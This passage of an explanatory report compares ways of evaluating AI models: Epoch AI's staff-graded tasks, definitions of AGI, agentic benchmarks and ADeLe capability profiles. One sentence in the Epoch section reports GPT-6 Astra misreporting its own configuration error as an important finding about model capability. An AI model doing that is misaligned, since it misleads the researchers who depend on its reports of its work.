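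Saturation can also be good news, since it may mean the models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark developers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, and to publish the uncertainty of its scores so that others can see when that point has come.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

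The remaining tasks were much harder for the models. Epoch AI's staff grade the work against the requirements they would set for an employee, and a score of 100 percent means the organisation could hand the task over to the model. In the October round of 11 tasks, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 percent.

In November, Hong reported on six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. None met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

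All the tasks come from one small research organisation. Still, a plausible reason why a model can lead an index without meeting an employer's standard is that most benchmarks in an index have answers that are easy to grade. In the October round, the models did better at clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than at jobs that required judgement.

In a pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, and 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a graphic so crowded that it was hard to read.

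The 65 percent average also depends on how the requirements are weighted. Models may have met mainly the easier ones, for instance by suggesting promising research directions but not experiments that anyone could run. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that the figure doesn't mean models are 65 percent of the way to automation. Epoch AI would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

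## Whether finishing work should be the standard of capability

Agentic tests make up 60 percent of the current Artificial Analysis index. Anyone who judges a model's capability only by the work it finishes would raise that share to 100 percent. OpenAI's charter supports that view with one of the best-known definitions in the field, describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other researchers define a capable or general AI by its range of mental abilities, the variety of tasks it can do or how efficiently it learns. The definition a reader uses can change which of two models ranks higher.

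### What rival definitions reward

Under OpenAI's definition, a model that answered every medical question correctly but left doctors to act on the answers would not count as AGI, because it isn't autonomous. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares definitions of AGI by what each one counts as an achievement. According to the paper, the best defence of an economic definition is that it measures the effect on work, which is what society cares about. The objection is that economic value isn't a mental ability. A system can replace workers because it is cheap, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody gets paid.

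In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but leaves out the earlier definition of AGI. His statement that users should "reliably be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks" still makes finished work the standard, but adds reliability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people instead of with jobs. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models in ten domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, scored 57 percent. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning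 new things. The researchers describe their subject as human-level AI, "not economy-level AI", and say the score doesn't directly predict automation.

Weighting the ten domains equally can hide a serious weakness. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a model scoring 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage still gets 9 points from those two domains, even though it can't retain anything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a model with a total of 90 percent and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

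A framework from Google DeepMind, by Morris and colleagues, separates depth of capability (performance) from breadth (generality). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes it as defining performance as how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. A chess program can have superhuman performance and almost no generality. The framework grades autonomy separately, so a model isn't rated lower on performance or generality because it needs a person to act for it.

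Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also grade generality by the range of tasks a system can handle. They add grades for autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy (a system's power to affect its surroundings) and report the four grades as a profile.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By his definition, a model that learns to fill in a tax form from three examples is more intelligent than one that learns the same skill from a million. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. Critics object that they may measure only a knack for one kind of puzzle. Even a near-perfect score, such as GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, doesn't show how much training the model needed.

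Developers' safety frameworks use another standard, the harm a model could enable. Hendrycks and colleagues define some types of AI similarly, such as "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI, so a model could be dangerous enough to need special precautions even if it does poorly on a general test.

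Whether AGI already exists can depend on these differences. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that leading models already meet reasonable standards of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine a similar claim, that models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the ten-domain test or Chollet's definition, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that models were replacing workers.

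### The argument for ranking models by finished work

The case for the agentic standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters about a model is what it gets done.
2. Agentic benchmarks measure what gets done.
3. Finishing work already draws on knowledge and judgement, so testing these separately adds nothing.
4. Therefore, people should rank models by agentic performance.

Judging capability by finished work leaves out the many people who want only an answer or a piece of writing. Someone who asks whether a rash needs a doctor, or wants help with a eulogy, doesn't need an agent. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. It adds that a typical older relative may use AI all the time, but only through chat.

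A defender can reply that advice also gets things done, through the person who follows it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of efficacy, which runs from 0 to 5, supports this reply. A system that can act only through people can still reach 4 if its influence is great enough, while one that acts directly on the physical world but has little effect there gets 3.

The same reply applies to dangerous knowledge. A model that tells a skilled attacker the one step they were missing needs no tools, because the attacker does the rest. If "what it gets done" includes everything people do with a model's answers, the premise is hard to deny.

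**Agentic benchmarks measure what gets done.** This premise is false if "gets done" has that broad meaning. An agentic benchmark records the changes a model makes with its own tools, not whether a patient understood the advice or an attacker found the missing step. The argument works only if "gets done" means the same thing in both premises, and no single meaning makes both true.

Even for delegated work, the tests mainly cover jobs with fixed instructions and easily checked results. It is also unclear which systems the tests should cover. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for the user, while Anthropic requires the model to direct its own process. A fixed script that calls a model at each step could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

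If agentic tests are too unrealistic, the natural response is to build more realistic ones. Epoch AI's favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. The agent has to deal with whatever customers and suppliers do, which few benchmarks require. But one café is a case study, and it would be hard to test fifty models on the same month of business. Exams are much further from real work than any agentic test, so the lack of realism in agentic tests is no reason to go back to exams when choosing an agent.

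Finishing work tests knowledge and judgement, but only the knowledge each task needs. Repairing a thousand programs doesn't show whether an agent knows which painkillers are safe in pregnancy. Adding medical tasks would help, but a benchmark can't include a task for every fact users might ask about, and questions cost far less to run than tasks.

A score for finished work also doesn't show how the model did it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to make up for a weakness. For example, developers put all of a project's files into the prompt because the model can't learn the project over time. This gets the work done, but it fails when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

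Failures can be just as hard to interpret. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise that combines ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model can fail this exercise, or a long task, by making one mistake on something it understands.

A company with one fixed process may not need to know why an agent succeeds at it. If the agent handles 98 percent of the company's invoices correctly, the company doesn't need to know how well it would do on a history quiz. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate tests for ten mental faculties, but it also says that these tests can't replace trying a system on the work it will do. The reasons for the agent's success start to matter when the process changes.

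Exam and agentic scores are strongly correlated, which a defender could also cite as evidence that separate tests are redundant. But if the correlation made exams unnecessary, it would make agentic tests unnecessary too. The correlation is also weaker among models of similar age and strength.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that people should rank models by agentic performance when they want to hand over well-specified work. It does not support using the same ranking to choose a model for advice or prose, or to judge how dangerous a model is.

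### Two imagined models

Suppose one model, Scholar, can answer any question but can't carry out a ten-step task. Another, Clerk, can carry out any specified task but knows little beyond it.

Scholar and Clerk need some limits, because neither could exist quite as described. A model that answered every question could get through a long task if a harness kept prompting it with "What should I type next?" A model that could do every task would have to know history, since taking a history exam is a task. So Scholar answers any self-contained question but loses track of what it has already done, whatever harness it runs in. Clerk completes any job whose instructions and files contain the facts it needs.

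| Standard | Scholar | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Fails, because it can't work autonomously | Passes if people can specify most valuable work in enough detail |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Loses points for planning and working memory | Loses points for general knowledge and recall |
| Morris and colleagues' performance and generality | Very general if the tasks are questions | Very general if the tasks are specified jobs |
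| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile | Many subjects, but only simple goals | Complex goals, but not the top level |
| Chollet's efficiency in learning | Depends on how much training it needed | Depends on how much training it needed |
| Harm it could enable | Can supply knowledge that a person lacks | Can carry out a plan that a person supplies |

One model clearly comes out ahead only under OpenAI's charter, and even that result depends on how much of a job consists of working out what needs doing. A manager who has to specify every task completely has already done some of the valuable work. Clerk can't reach Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level of goal complexity because that level includes interpreting vague objectives.

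On the ten-domain test, neither model reaches the 100 percent that counts as AGI. Clerk could lose all 20 points for general knowledge and recall and still score 80. Scholar could get all 40 points for those two domains, mathematics, and reading and writing. The rest of its score would depend on its reasoning, memory, vision, hearing and speed. Clerk might well score higher, but that would be because the test gives the ten domains equal weight, and other weights would be just as defensible.

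The wording of a harm threshold also affects which models it covers. A model meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of Pandemic AI only if it can both engineer and produce a pathogen. Scholar can't produce anything, and Clerk can't engineer anything without instructions, so the definition, read literally, covers neither. Yet Scholar could be extremely dangerous if someone with a laboratory used it. Unlike an agentic benchmark, a threshold based on what a model enables a person to do would detect that danger.

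A patient who wants to know whether two drugs are safe together should use Scholar, while a company that wants 400 expense claims checked against its policy should use Clerk. Under the agentic standard, Clerk is the more capable model in both cases. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that any case for or against valuing breadth depends on which practical outcomes people want. A buyer could also connect the two models so that Clerk can query Scholar, but, as with web search, Clerk would have to detect when a query was needed.

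### How ADeLe matches a model to a task

Evaluators could report several abilities separately and compare them with what a task requires, instead of ranking models. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose using people as the reference. They would give the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each of ten faculties. Creativity isn't one of the ten, because people disagree about quality, so a system that writes well would get credit only indirectly, for example through its ability to generate varied ideas.

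ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method developed by Zhou and colleagues, compares a model directly with the task. The researchers wrote scoring guides for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Each guide describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people agreed on.

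To measure one ability, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher and plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand. They fit an S-shaped curve and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the result for natural science was 4.3. METR finds a time horizon in much the same way. One of ADeLe's 18 demands, called volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so a time horizon resembles a single score in an ADeLe profile.

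An ability level also depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama answered 62 percent of these science questions correctly. If a tester copied the level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40 percent, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability level of 4.3.

The next step is to compare the two profiles. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands them at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 of the second ability, which the model has only at level 2. The same comparison would match Scholar to the drug question and Clerk to the expense claims. It would also show that neither model would meet all the demands of work that needs both deep knowledge and many steps.

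For more exact predictions, the researchers train a small program on each model's past results. Microsoft's *ADeLe* page reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but that seems to be a misreading. In the ADeLe Team's own chart, GPT-4o's 0.88 is the chance that the method ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The 0.88 is for new questions from familiar tasks, and GPT-4o's score falls to 0.85 on unfamiliar ones. Across all 15 models, scores on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, so the predictions are still useful for deciding what to check.

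The same ratings can show whether a benchmark tests what its creators intended. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team listed every ability the benchmark claimed to measure or did measure, then calculated the share that were both claimed and measured. The highest share was 40 percent, and nine benchmarks scored zero. The shares are low partly because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it has enough questions at every level of that ability.

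ADeLe's first version covers only text questions, and the 15 models it evaluated date from early 2025 or before. It can't yet profile an agent that works with tools for several hours.

### A study of workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied a similar method to jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They think companies should care more about whether an AI model's failures are predictable than about whether its average score is high. Knowing that an athlete can clear any bar up to two metres makes planning easy, but knowing that they cleared 85 percent of their jumps helps little unless the heights are also known.

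The researchers had two AI models rate 19,535 benchmark questions for 18 mental capabilities. They dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups, because many questions required several at once. They then estimated the profiles of six models, three from Google and three from OpenAI.

To find out what jobs require, they surveyed workers in six areas, from warehouses to programming, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by choosing five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. A model's suitability for an activity is then

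log suitability = sum over capabilities of (weight × log capability)

where the weights are the workers' average points, scaled to add up to 1. Suppose an activity needs only language and planning. Model A has log capabilities of 4.0 for language and 2.0 for planning, while model B has 3.5 and 4.0. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, A gets 3.2 and B gets 3.7. A comes out ahead only if language has more than 80 percent of the weight.

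The six models had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were best at stored knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst at planning actions and reasoning about objects. Their scores differed much more in planning than in knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, and the next best model scored 2.37. The activities were also similar. In almost all of them, workers gave most of their points to planning, memory and language.

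As a result, matching models to activities hardly changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. The clearest exceptions were among the lower-ranked models in social activities. For building rapport, the small GPT-4o mini rose to third of the six models.

This result weakens the case for replacing rankings with profiles. It also gives some support to the agentic standard, since agentic tests differ from exams mainly by adding planning. But the choice of models made a stable ranking likely. Four of the six were small or old, and changing how the scores are weighted can't change the winner when one model is ahead on nearly everything. A better test would compare six leading models from the same month with different strengths.

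The study also has no results from real work. Workers rated how important each capability was, not how much of it a task requires. Checking a safety valve may depend almost entirely on attention and still be easy. The suitability scores therefore compare models but don't give their chances of success. The models had no tools, and the questions involved little long-term planning, so the models could differ more as agents than their profiles suggest.

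Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which models and tasks to try out. They compare this to hiring, where an aptitude test can produce a shortlist but the new employee still has a probationary period.
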